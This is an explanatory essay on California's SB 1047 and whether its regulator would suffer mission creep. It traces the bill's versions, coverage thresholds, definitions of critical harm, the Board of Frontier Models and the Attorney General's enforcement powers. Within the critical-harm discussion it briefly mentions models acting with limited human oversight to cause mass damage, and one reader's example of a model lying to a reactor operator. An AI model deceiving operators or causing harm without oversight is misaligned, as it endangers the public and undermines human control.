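# How Scott Wiener and other defenders of SB 1047 answered the mission-creep objection

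## The bill and the objection that its regulator would expand

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have placed safety duties on companies training the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February 2024. Both houses passed it by the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting mainly that it covered models based on their size rather than the settings people use them in.

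Among many other complaints about the bill, critics predicted that a regulator created to guard against catastrophes would drift into regulating AI in general. This gradual growth of a public body's work beyond its original purpose is usually called mission creep. Because the bill never took effect, there is no record of how officials would have used their powers, and both sides had to argue from the text and from how they expected politicians and civil servants to behave.

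### What developers would have had to do

The bill's main duties fell on developers of a "covered model", an AI model that cost more than $100 million to train and used a large enough amount of computing. Computing is counted in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations, and the total roughly measures the size of a training run. A company could also come under the bill by fine-tuning an existing model, which means training it further, usually at a small fraction of the original cost. Only very large fine-tuning runs counted.

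The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler 2024) describes the duties in the final text. Before training a model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, build a way to shut down the copies under the developer's control, and write a safety and security protocol, a plan for testing for and limiting the risk of critical harm. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause such harm, put safeguards in place, and take reasonable steps to make the model's actions traceable to it. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. Each year, the developer had to review the protocol, get an outside audit, and submit a statement of compliance to the state's Attorney General.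 Developers had to take "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law, which means the care a prudent person would take in the circumstances.

Other parts of the bill protected whistleblowers, made operators of large computing clusters check who their customers were, and laid plans for a public computing cluster. These provisions play little part in the dispute over mission creep.

For most of the bill's life, developers would have sent their certifications, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division, according to the legislative summaries collected on CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) page. In August Wiener removed the Division, and the Attorney General became the recipient. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models stayed in the bill and kept some of the Division's tasks. The sequence matters because much of the argument depends on which text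 was in print on a given day. The dates of the printed texts below follow LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024).

| Date in 2024 | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener introduces the bill |
| 21 May | The Senate passes it, 32–1 |
| 5 June | An amended text appears |
| 18 June | An Assembly committee hears the bill, with proposed amendments that put the Division under a five-member board |
| 20 June and 3 July | Two more amended texts appear |
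| 15 August | Wiener makes major amendments, among them the removal of the Division; revised texts follow on 19 and 22 August |
| 28 and 29 August | The Assembly passes the bill, 48–16, and the Senate approves the amended version, 30–9 |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes it |

### Who defended it

Wiener, the bill's author, decided which amendments to accept. He told Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, that it was "a light touch, basic safety bill", and he pointed to other bills then before the legislature that dealt with deepfakes and algorithmic discrimination. The existence of those bills bears on the mission-creep objection because it implies that California could deal with everyday AI harms without expanding SB 1047. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from his office, Wiener said he wanted a law because nobody can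 enforce AI companies' voluntary promises.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and the youth group Encode Justice co-sponsored the bill. In the California legislature, a sponsor is an outside organisation that promotes a bill alongside the legislator who carries it. The Action Fund is the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. The Action Fund's senior policy counsel, Nathan Calvin, argued for the bill publicly, including on The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Examining SB 1047, California's Proposed AI Legislation*, where he appeared with the critic Dean Ball.

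Zvi Mowshowitz had no such role. He writes a long-running newsletter on AI and read successive versions of the bill line by line. He published a condensed defence of it in the magazine Asterisk, *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?*, which sorted the objections into helpful critiques, misreadings and alarmism. People who distrusted the legislature took his reading seriously. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, describes starting out sceptical and coming round after Mowshowitz had gone through the text. Mowshowitz was independent of Wiener but not neutral, since he wanted a stronger bill than the one he ended up defending. When Wiener amended the bill in early June, Mowshowitz (2024), in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, complained that industry lobbyists had bullied the senator into weakening it.

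### Ball's argument

Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, gave the fullest statement of the objection in *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, an essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. The essay dates from the week of 17 June 2024. It opens with a list of his other publications that week, including *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation* (2024), an article with Rozenshtein that the legal site Lawfare ran on 17 June. In a reply to a reader beneath the essay, Ball also mentions a new generation of Anthropic models out "just today", which fits the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June.

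Mowshowitz credits both Ball and the economist Tyler Cowen with the mission-creep warning. But the post on Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution's *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill*, is an earlier email from Ball that attacks the bill on other grounds, namely the difficulty of guaranteeing that nobody will misuse a general-purpose tool and the threat to open-source models. The argument that the regulator would grow appears in the June essay, at least in a form detailed enough to test.

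He objects to any regulation of AI models themselves rather than of what people do with them. He uses SB 1047 as a template because he knows it well and because it came closer to becoming law than any other bill of its kind. He asks the reader to grant two plausible assumptions. The first is that over ten to twenty years, and perhaps sooner, AI will clash with the economic interests of entrenched groups such as doctors, lawyers and teachers. The second is that regulators feel political pressure, either from those groups directly or from politicians who answer to them.

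Ball then asks the reader to imagine being a new employee of the Frontier Model Division, hired to watch for catastrophes. If catastrophes occur, he thinks the employee will matter less than expected, because the FBI will not leave an attack on a water treatment plant to a small office in Sacramento. If none occur, the employee will have very little to do. On Ball's reading, the Division could not approve or reject models and only received and filed documents.

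The staff of such an office have to justify both the office and their own jobs. Ball does not assume they are cynical, but he argues that people hired to police a danger will look for something to police, whether or not that danger ever appears.

In Ball's example, the political pressure comes from the schools. Suppose many parents begin to teach their children at home with AI, or move them to private schools that use AI to keep fees low. Public enrolment falls, some schools close, and staff lose their jobs. Teachers' unions are among the strongest political forces in California, and even the threat of this would alarm much of the state's political class. School closures are outside the Division's remit, but the models doing the teaching are probably ones it oversees. Ball expects the largest general-purpose models to beat specialised ones over time, so the best tutor, legal assistant and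 medical adviser will tend to be the same few covered models. Legislators and unions then ask whether the models are biased, whether they follow the state curriculum, and what happens when a child asks how to build a bomb. Ball concedes that the Division has no statutory authority to investigate any of this, but it is the agency that knows about frontier models, and legislators control its budget.

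So the employee goes back to the developer's safety documents. Experts disagree about what good AI safety practice is, and it changes quickly, so an official who wants to find fault with the documents generally can. The official can question, for example, whether the company has really given the assurance of safety that the statute demands. The Division or the Attorney General then sends a stern letter, followed perhaps by a subpoena for internal records and then a civil suit. The stated ground is catastrophic risk, although the actual motive is the schools.

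A judge decides the suit, but in Ball's story the agency grows whether or not the state wins. The legislators who asked for help reward the agency's cooperation in the next session with more staff and wider authority. The understanding of what counts as a hazardous capability shifts with the times. Ball writes that this kind of regulation gets out of hand later, through contact with the political system around it, rather than on its first day.

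### How much the argument proves

Ball's account in Hyperdimensional is a thought experiment. He names no agency that went through these stages, and his conclusion that such a regulator "almost guarantees" obstruction of many beneficial uses is stronger than a hypothetical can support. A reader offered the nearest precedent in the comments, California's environmental review law, which litigants have used to treat noise from college students as a form of pollution. Ball agreed and added that such problems get worse the more general-purpose the regulated thing is. The law is a fair example of a statute serving ends its drafters did not have in mind, but it is weaker support for Ball's mechanism because lawsuits by outsiders drive its expansion much more than idle officials do.

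Another reader pointed out that the technology industry also has lobbyists and money, and could use them to make sure the Division did nothing. Ball accepted this as a real possibility, especially because fees from AI companies would have paid for the Division's staff. But a regulator controlled by AI companies would be unlikely to harass them on behalf of the teachers' unions. The two forecasts could still each come true at different times or for different firms, and Ball does not say which he thinks is more likely.

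The argument also depends on the catastrophes not happening. A supporter of the bill told Ball that he already expected political abuse and thought it was worth accepting in exchange for protection against catastrophic risk. Ball replied that he had little to offer someone who held that view, and that he was writing for the many people, Wiener probably among them, who believed the bill had few downsides. Hyperdimensional's earlier *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz* had traced Ball and Mowshowitz's disagreement over the bill to a deeper one about whether AI threatens human existence at all. Someone who thinks that danger is high can accept every step of the school example and still want the regulator. The objection is therefore strongest against the claim the bill's defenders chose to make, that SB 1047 was light and narrow.

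### Three ways the law could have grown

Ball's story runs together several things that call for different answers.

Critics feared that officials might use the powers the bill gave them to widen its scope. The bill required a state body to update the definition of a covered model by regulation, and Ball thought that in the June text this would let the Division cover almost any fine-tuned model it liked. The AI executive Daniel Jeffries warned Goldman more bluntly about a small unelected board and rules that "can change overnight". Some supporters shared the concern. Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast on which Calvin and Ball debated, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047* that he nearly withdrew his tentative support when one set of revisions seemed to give the board too much power. By August he backed the bill, though he mistakenly described the board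 as entirely gone; Wiener had removed the Division. A careful reading of the bill can mostly settle whether the fear was sound.

Officials might also leave the scope alone and use narrow powers for other ends. For example, they might send a company a letter about its safety paperwork when their real concern is schools. A tight definition of critical harm helps here only if someone can hold officials to it. That depends on what they could demand without going to court, what they would have to prove in court, and how much trouble they could cause a company even if it eventually won.

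Lastly, the legislature might pass a wider law. No wording in SB 1047 could prevent this, because one legislature cannot bind the next. The two sides can argue about whether enacting SB 1047, with officials and a constituency attached to it, would make a broader law more or less likely. One of Ball's readers on Hyperdimensional thought it would make one less likely, because a scandal in a state with no AI regulator would produce a panicked law that was broader and worse than SB 1047. Ball called the worry reasonable but thought there were much cheaper ways to address it than a permanent agency.

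A defence can answer one of these concerns without addressing the others. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), the staff analysis for the 18 June hearing, said that the $100 million threshold "cannot be altered except by future legislative action". This answers well the fear that officials would lower the figure themselves, but it does not address pretextual enforcement, and it explicitly concedes that a later legislature could change the number.

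The answers available to the bill's defenders depended on when they replied to Ball, because the text kept changing. It was changing the week he wrote, and he still used the term "hazardous capability" where the committee's version has "critical harm". Anyone who answered him in June had to defend a bill that included a Frontier Model Division. From the middle of August, a defender could correctly say that the Division was no longer in the bill, though this does not show that Ball had misread the earlier text. Its removal went some way towards what he had asked for. When a reader asked how to avoid the dynamic he described, Ball said that narrow interventions were best left to the Attorney General or other law enforcement, and that his trouble with SB 1047 was "creating people who do nothing but work on regulating advanced AI models". The June version already gave enforcement to the Attorney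 General. The August amendments also sent developers' compliance statements and incident reports to the Attorney General, and dropped the office those people would have staffed. The day after the veto, in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, Ball still called the bill sweeping, and listed among its provisions a new industry of AI safety auditors with a regulator to oversee it.

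## Which models and harms the bill covered, and who could change that

Defenders of the bill usually answered Ball first by saying that it left very little room for mission creep, because it applied only to a few companies training very expensive models and officials could not extend it to anyone else. From the start, Senator Scott Wiener's office promised in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* that the duties would not apply to "startups developing less potent models". This defense had a major flaw in June but was very nearly right by August.

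### The coverage rule in each version

LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) lists ten amended texts between 20 March and 22 August. These texts contained four different coverage rules.

| Text | A new model fell under the bill if | Responsibility passed to a fine-tuner who used | Figures officials could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring, to May | training took more than 10^26 FLOP, or the model should perform about as well as one that size | no amount was enough | none |
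| 5 June | training took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million | more than 25% of the original model's computing | none |
| 20 June and 3 July | same as 5 June | at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP | both FLOP figures, from 2027 |
| August | same as 5 June | at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, costing more than $10 million | both FLOP figures, from 2027 |

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the staff analysis for a hearing on 2 April, shows that the spring version of the bill also covered a smaller model if it could reasonably be expected to perform similarly on common benchmarks. Wiener had agreed to delete the words "in 2024" from part of this definition, but Mowshowitz, comparing the old and new texts in June, still thought the standard was the performance that 10^26 FLOP would have achieved in 2024. If he was right, the bill would have covered more models every year without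 any official action, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. However, a developer was exempt from most of the duties if it could give reasonable assurance that a model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one.

On 20 May, Wiener (2024) told critics in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* that the requirements applied only to an extremely small set of developers. He was describing the market at the time. He wrote that the models were "today costing over $100 million dollars", but the bill did not yet limit coverage by dollar cost. The legal test, which he gave in brackets, was 10^26 FLOP or similar capabilities. He acknowledged good-faith worries that the wording could burden smaller developers and academics, and said he was considering changes to the definitions of covered and derivative models.

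He announced the main change at a town hall soon afterwards. As Transformer reported in *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*, a model would have to pass the FLOP test and cost at least $100 million to train to be covered. Under the June text, that cost was based on the developer's reasonable assessment of average cloud-computing prices, and the $100 million threshold would rise with inflation from 2026.

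Mowshowitz disliked this change, which he called "The Big Flip". In *SB 1047 Is Weakened* he wrote, "Where the law previously strengthened over time, now it weakens further." Computing gets cheaper, so $100 million buys a bigger model each year. After 5 June, the bill's coverage would therefore have narrowed through the passage of time alone, as developers became able to build stronger models without reaching that threshold.

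### The power to move the FLOP figures

Two weeks later the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection restored some flexibility with amendments that let the Frontier Model Division reset both FLOP thresholds by regulation, beginning in 2027. The committee's staff saw possible reasons to lower or raise the main threshold. The most advanced models of the day had taken roughly a tenth of 10^26 FLOP to train, and a model of that size might one day be able to cause a critical harm, which would justify a lower threshold. A higher one would make sense if models trained with 10^26 FLOP turned out to be harmless, because the Division would otherwise waste time on them.

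The staff's evidence on fine-tuning mostly suggested a lower threshold than the one proposed, though they did not propose a lower figure themselves. They cited OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). According to leaked figures, GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. Yet the proposed threshold for fine-tuning was nearly a third of the computing used to train the smallest covered model. The staff doubted that an original developer could guarantee a model's safety through that much retraining by somebody else. A lower threshold would have moved duties from the large developer to smaller companies adapting its model.

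Y Combinator, which funds startups, had objected that 10^26 FLOP might not track the risks of future models. Wiener (2024) replied on 1 July, in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, that the Division could now change the figure based on the latest science and input from academics, industry and open-source developers. He presented this new power as a strength, saying that a more flexible threshold would let the bill "adapt as we learn more about AI safety and risk". Ball had warned about this discretion some ten days earlier.

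In Hyperdimensional, Ball made a narrow point about drafting. The $100 million test applied to newly trained models. A fine-tuned version of a covered model faced no dollar test, only a FLOP threshold, which he said the Division could change "at will". He saw no reason why the Division couldn't set different thresholds for different industries, or one so low that nearly every model used in education or legal services came under its jurisdiction.

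"At will" overstated the Division's power, because it had to act by regulation, and the new figure had to reflect the scientific literature and widely accepted standards and pick out the models posing the greatest risk of enabling critical harms. The committee's staff thought this left the Division's discretion "considerably constrained". The amendments also referred to a single fine-tuning threshold, which fits badly with separate ones for schools and law firms. But none of those criteria set a minimum. If 10^26 FLOP costs $70 million, a fine-tuning run of 10^22 FLOP costs $7,000, and the Division would have had an arguable case for a threshold that low if it could connect it to evidence about risk.

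Ball read the June text more accurately on this point than Wiener did. Wiener wrote in the July letter that "only models that cost over $100 million to train are covered", which was untrue of fine-tuned models. Elsewhere in the letter, he correctly said that a developer had to spend $100 million on training or use massive amounts of computing on fine-tuning.

The August amendments closed the gap. Calvin explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that anyone who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model would have no obligations as a developer, and that no government agency could change that figure. Tuning that someone else had done before releasing the model did not count toward the threshold. A company that spent $1 million adapting a frontier model into a tutor would therefore have stayed outside the bill even if officials changed the FLOP figures. Mowshowitz's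 *Guide to SB 1047*, written in August about the nearly final bill, listed the old worry under "Moot or False Claim". The worry was moot by then, though it had fairly described the Division's power in June.

One change, by contrast, loosened the instructions to officials. The June amendments had said the updated FLOP figures must pick out the models posing the greatest risk. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the text sent to the governor, required them to pick out models posing "significant risk". But how officials read that phrase mattered much less because both kinds of model also had dollar minimums.

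Neither Calvin nor Mowshowitz mentions an oddity in the final wording on fine-tuning. A fine-tuned copy counted as a "covered model derivative", for which the original developer remained responsible, if the fine-tuning stayed under the FLOP figure and cost more than $10 million. Taken literally, this meant that cheaper fine-tunes were neither covered models nor covered model derivatives. This was probably a drafting error, since Mowshowitz assumed that the original developer was responsible for fine-tunes below $10 million. If a court had followed the literal wording, the bill would have been narrower than its defenders thought.

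### Could officials only shrink the coverage?

Mowshowitz argued in the *Guide* that officials could take models out of the bill but could not add any "in any meaningful way". He had been struck by an informal survey in which only about a quarter of people were confident that lowering the $100 million threshold would require a new law.

His argument depends on the bill's requirement that a new model pass two tests. Its training run had to exceed a FLOP threshold, initially 10^26, and cost more than $100 million. Officials could change only the FLOP threshold. Raising it far enough would always remove models from coverage. Lowering it would add models only while reaching the threshold cost more than $100 million, because otherwise any run costing more than $100 million would already exceed the threshold.

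In June, Mowshowitz had cited rough estimates of p by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Clark put it at $70 million, or $110 million for a developer renting A100s, an older Nvidia chip. The table shows the calculation for both prices and the same reasoning applied to fine-tuning.

| Price of 10^26 FLOP | $100 million buys | New models that a lower FLOP figure could add | $10 million buys | Fine-tunes that a lower FLOP figure could add |
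|---|---|---|---|---|
| $70 million | 1.43 × 10^26 FLOP | none | 1.43 × 10^25 FLOP | runs costing $10–21 million |
| $110 million | 0.91 × 10^26 FLOP | runs of 0.91–1 × 10^26 FLOP, costing $100–110 million | 0.91 × 10^25 FLOP | runs costing $10–33 million |

The argument is strong for new models. At the lower price of compute, every training run that costs $100 million already exceeds 10^26 FLOP, so lowering the FLOP threshold changes nothing. At the higher price, lowering it would let officials bring a narrow range of additional models under the bill, all costing more than $100 million. Clark also expected Nvidia's next chips to reduce the price much further, and officials were not due to reset any threshold until 2027.

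The argument is weaker for fine-tuning. At either of Clark's prices, a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP costs well over $10 million, so officials could have brought in more companies by lowering the compute threshold. Mowshowitz answered this by presuming that such a run would cost less than $10 million by January 2027, which would require the price of 10^26 FLOP to fall below about $33 million, less than half of Clark's lower estimate. He said he was "very confident" about the equivalent forecast for new models but only presumed this one. Even if he was wrong, the companies affected would each have been spending more than $10 million on a single fine-tuning run, and few makers of school or legal software do that.

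Mowshowitz also wrote, in a short history of the thresholds, that the dollar test was a response to fears about the Division's discretion. This is true of the $10 million test, but the $100 million test was in print on 5 June, before the committee gave the Division any power over the figures.

The final bill therefore gave officials almost no room to bring in new companies. SB 53, a later California bill, proposed even less, since the state's Department of Technology could only advise the legislature on redefining the bill's scope, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. But Ball's example about schools does not depend on adding companies, because SB 1047 would have covered the models in it from the first day. The main issue for their developers was which harms an official could hold them responsible for.

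### The listed catastrophes

No agency could amend the definition of critical harm. In the final text it had four parts:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, resulting in mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
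- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and causes death, great bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property, through conduct that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it;
- "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity.

In each case, a covered model or a derivative of one had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. The definition excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harms from a larger piece of software to which the model made no material contribution. It also excluded harms that the developer did not cause or materially enable by creating, storing, using or releasing the model.

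Wiener had described the aim in May as "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what people can already do with tools like Google. He contrasted asking an AI how to make a bomb, which a search engine can answer, with using one to design a novel biological weapon and a plan to deploy it. Under the spring text, a harm counted only if it would be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model. The Assembly committee's staff thought this test excluded too much. They gave the example of an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree, which the bill might not cover because the robot's maker could just as easily have used a knife. The committee replaced the test with an exclusion for publicly accessible information, and in August Wiener added the requirement of material enablement and the other two exclusions. Calvin said that if a model pulled together obscure virology papers with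 an expert's skill and someone used the result to release a bioweapon, the papers being public would not excuse the developer.

The third item on the list changed more than the others. In the spring it covered any autonomous conduct that would be a crime if a human did it. A reader of Mowshowitz's June post objected to a new phrase, "with the necessary mental state", arguing that almost anything is a crime if you assume a bad enough state of mind. The reader thought the phrase might be fine if courts read "autonomously" narrowly enough to exclude merely telling a person something, but that this reading would miss real dangers, such as a model lying to a reactor operator. The committee then limited the item to serious or violent felonies. The final version dropped that limit and replaced "autonomously" with "limited human oversight". Both changes widened the item, but it still excluded ordinary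 crime because it required mass casualties or $500 million of damage.

### The catch-all

From the spring onwards, the bill included a fourth, open-ended item that Wiener's public summaries tended to leave out. In his May letter, he promised that the bill applied "only to concrete and specific risks" and mentioned weapons, infrastructure and cybercrime. When the bill passed the Assembly, his office, in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, named weapons, automated crime and cyberattacks on infrastructure.

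Critics worried that "comparable severity" would come to mean any $500 million of damage, however spread out. Mowshowitz had answered them in the spring by pointing to the rest of the list. The cyberattack item requires an attack on critical infrastructure as well as $500 million of damage, and the item on autonomous crime also requires more than a sum of money. Those extra requirements would be pointless if $500 million were enough by itself. He concluded that other harms had to be similarly acute, and suggested a very large riot as an example. He thought a great many medical errors or malware emails might also qualify, but only if they caused billions of dollars in losses that would not have happened without the model. He also proposed specifying that the harm must be acute and not a side effect of beneficial use, but the final text does not include this wording.

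Some of his readers were unconvinced. One pointed out that the bill did not define "severity", and that a court could plausibly take it to mean similar cost. Another found Mowshowitz's argument fairly persuasive but wanted to hear from a lawyer. In another reply, a reader said that having an argument does not make the text clear, and described how a court might reject Mowshowitz's. It could say that the named harms count at $500 million, while unnamed harms count if they are worse in kind and cost less, or milder in kind and cost more. The list would then still have a purpose, but the catch-all would exclude hardly anything.

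Courts would more likely have adopted Mowshowitz's reading. They commonly avoid readings that make part of a statute pointless, and they commonly interpret a general phrase at the end of a list by the specific items before it. The sceptical reader's version gives the general phrase a purpose but fits poorly with the specific items, because milder harms that cause more expensive damage are very different from nerve agents or a disabled power grid. The bill did give courts some reason to read it broadly, since its seventh section called for liberal construction "to effectuate its purposes". The findings describe those purposes as guarding against novel threats to public safety and security, with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks as the examples. A determined Attorney General might have argued on that basis that the bill covered several billion dollars of automated fraud. It would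 have been much harder to argue that it covered a biased history lesson or a closed school, however large the sums involved, because neither is a grave harm to public safety and security.

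## What the state bodies and the Attorney General could do

Ball's school example only works if an official has enough power to make trouble for a company over something other than catastrophes. Defenders of the bill replied that it created no such official. They said the Frontier Model Division could only collect paperwork and give advice, and that anyone who wanted to punish a developer had to persuade a court. They were wrong about the advice in the spring, when developers had to follow it. Their description was mostly right by August, although the final bill made one of the Attorney General's powers easier to use.

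### The Division's duties

The California Legislature's text of 16 April gave the Division a long list of duties, which did not include a power to approve or reject a model. The Division would review developers' annual certifications and publish summaries of them, publish safety incident reports with the names removed, and advise the Attorney General on possible violations. It would issue safety guidance, describe the kinds of AI incident that might count as a state of emergency, draft model jury instructions, and charge developers fees to cover its costs. Two other duties had little to do with developers' compliance: advising legislators, on request, about AI bills of any kind, and monitoring "the functioning of markets for artificial intelligence models". Both had been removed by June.

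In his May *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, Mowshowitz said the bill did not create a new agency to regulate AI, because the Division would sit inside the existing Department of Technology. He also said the government did not have to approve models before release, because developers certified their own compliance and did not have to wait for anyone to review it. His point about approval was correct and important. His point about a new agency does little to answer Ball's argument, which concerns people hired to work only on frontier AI. They would face the same incentives in a division as in an agency.

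The spring text required developers to "implement all covered guidance", which meant guidance from the Division and from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, as well as industry best practices. Mowshowitz called it a good objection that this category was open-ended and could change, but he thought any reasonable system would need some way to issue new guidance as models improved.

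The April text gave the Division more than that. A developer's safety protocol had to meet any other criteria that the Division set out in guidance, and the annual certification had to include any other information the Division considered useful. So although the Division could not veto a model, it could tell the developer what to test, write down and report. The criteria had to serve the safety of models with hazardous capabilities, so the Division could not have used them for unrelated purposes, but they would have given plenty of room to an official who wanted to be difficult.

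In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took out all three provisions and put a five-member board in charge of the Division. *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, objected that this board could "dictate standards to developers". That was a fair description of the spring text, but under the June amendments developers would only have to "consider" the Division's guidance.

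The letter would have had a stronger case about audits. The spring text had required the Division to set up an optional scheme for accrediting auditors. Under the June amendments, no developer could release a covered model from 2028 onward without a certificate from a Division-accredited auditor. The committee's staff denied that the bill created a licensing regime, which was strictly correct because private auditors would issue the certificates. But they also wrote that the amendments let the Division "determine how strictly to enforce compliance", and cited this as a reason for a board to supervise it.

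### The sponsors' case

The sponsors' explainer, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, answered worries about burden by saying, as Wiener had, that the bill covered few developers. The explainer added that leading developers were already doing similar testing and had voluntarily committed to the White House to do so. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund told the Assembly committee that failing to act could endanger Californians and derail the benefits of AI.

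These arguments did not directly address what officials would do once they had an office. Calvin's point about the fixed $10 million minimum for fine-tuning came closer, but that minimum limited only which companies officials could regulate, not what they could ask of companies already covered. Mowshowitz answered Ball more directly about the Division, and Wiener about enforcement.

### From the Division to the Board

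Mowshowitz notes in his *Guide* that Anthropic had asked Wiener to remove the Division. The table follows the Division's main tasks from the April text through the June amendments to the California Legislature's final text.

| Task | April | June | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving compliance and incident reports | Division | Division | Attorney General |
| Advising the Attorney General on violations | Division | Division | no one |
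| Charging developers fees | Division | Division | no one |
| Safety guidance | Division; developers must implement it | Division; developers must consider it | Government Operations Agency, with the Board's approval; developers must consider it |
| Audits | Division runs optional accreditation | Division accredits auditors; developers need a certificate before release from 2028 | Agency writes binding rules for auditors, with the Board's approval; yearly audits from 2026 |

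Mowshowitz used the heading "Moot Claim" for the prediction that the Division would overregulate. He granted that regulators sometimes go looking for things to regulate and that some worry about regulation growing over time always remains, but he thought the politics were now far less concerning. He also saw a drawback to dropping the Division, which would have given California some staff who understood frontier models. He thought the government badly needed them.

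Ball disagreed, writing in *SB 1047 is Amended* that the Division still existed "in all but name" because the Board of Frontier Models had taken over most of its important functions. He expected the Board's guidelines to become rules in practice, whether or not they had legal force.

Ball was right that the rule-making survived. However, his school example depended mainly on an employee who reads companies' filings and brings in the Attorney General, and Wiener had removed those tasks from the bill. Under the final version, developers filed nothing with the Board, and the Board had no duty to advise the Attorney General. Like anyone else, its members could read the redacted protocols that developers had to publish.

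The Board was also less likely to have Ball's underemployed official among its members. The Governor would appoint five of the nine: one member from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The Speaker of the Assembly would choose two academics with expertise in AI, and the Senate Rules Committee would choose the other two. No member could have a financial interest in a company the Board regulated. The bill also barred members from any occupation "incompatible" with their duties, which suggests that its drafters expected them to have other jobs, and people with other jobs have less need to find work for the Board.

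The Board's members would not have been safe from political pressure, though. The bill required them to be free of outside influence, but whoever appointed a member could have removed them at any time. A Speaker who wanted to please the teachers' unions, for example, could have replaced two members. The Governor could also have appointed an executive officer to run the Board, and the Agency would always have had work to do because it had to issue new guidance and audit rules every year.

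The guidance had to concern the risk of critical harm and be consistent with guidance from NIST and the federal AI Safety Institute. Mowshowitz called "shall consider" a weak standard, under which guidance would help a court decide what was reasonable but nobody had to follow it. Ball's prediction is still plausible, since a cautious company would rather follow official guidance than explain to a court why it had not. Auditors would also have checked whether the company had considered it. But even if companies treated the guidance as compulsory, it would still cover only the risk of critical harm, for example through testing for biological weapons.

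The audit rules were binding, and an auditor who broke them intentionally or recklessly faced a fine. The rules governed how auditors worked, though, and auditors checked only whether developers had met the duties in the bill. The Agency could have made audits slow and expensive, but it could not have turned them into reviews of political bias. Mowshowitz cited a lightly traded prediction market that gave an 81% chance that an audit would be available for under $500,000, which is half a percent of the cost of the cheapest covered model.

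"In all but name" was therefore an exaggeration. The state would still have had people writing rules about frontier models, but it would no longer have had a specialist office reading each company's filings and looking for violations.

### The Attorney General's powers

Wiener defended the enforcement provisions by arguing that only the Attorney General could sue, that the office had limited resources, and that stopping a release would require meeting a high standard.

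He was right about who could sue a developer for breaking its safety duties. Employees could ask a court to protect them from retaliation, and people harmed by a model could still sue under existing law, but the bill gave the public no new right to sue. The point about resources became stronger in August, when the Attorney General took over the Division's filings without the fees that would have paid for reading them. The amendments of 16 April had also let the Attorney General choose whether to sue violators, instead of requiring it. This made it easier to ignore trivial violations, but also to single out particular developers.

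The June version of the bill set a high bar for stopping a release. According to the Assembly committee's summary, a court could issue an injunction or order a shutdown only in response to harm or "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". The final text lists injunctions among the available remedies without that condition. Mowshowitz included a "simplification of injunctive relief" in his list of the August changes but didn't explain that it removed a protection for developers.

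He still thought the bar was high, and it probably was for blocking a release outright. The bill banned a release only if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which the Attorney General would have had to show. Orders about paperwork would have been easier to get. A safety protocol had to describe six matters "in detail", including how the developer tested for risks from later modifications and when it would shut a model down. The Attorney General could have asked a court to make a developer fill a gap in its protocol even if the gap had hurt nobody.

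On 1 July Wiener told Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) that a suit required a catastrophe. The bill's text at the time, dated 20 June, incorporated the committee's amendments. In the committee's summary, injunctions, shutdowns and damages required harm or imminent risk, which is much less than a catastrophe. Fines were listed separately with no such condition, so a developer could have owed a fine for a violation that harmed nobody.

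Mowshowitz's reading of the August text also counts against Wiener's claim. He called limiting fines to cases of harm or imminent risk "a huge change", and found it rather scary that serious fines might now come only after a disaster. If Wiener's description had been accurate in July, this limit would not have been a change.

Under the final text, the Attorney General could seek a fine for a violation that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. For a first violation, the maximum fine was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and for each later violation it was 30%. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, those limits would be $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also seek damages, including punitive damages, and legal costs.

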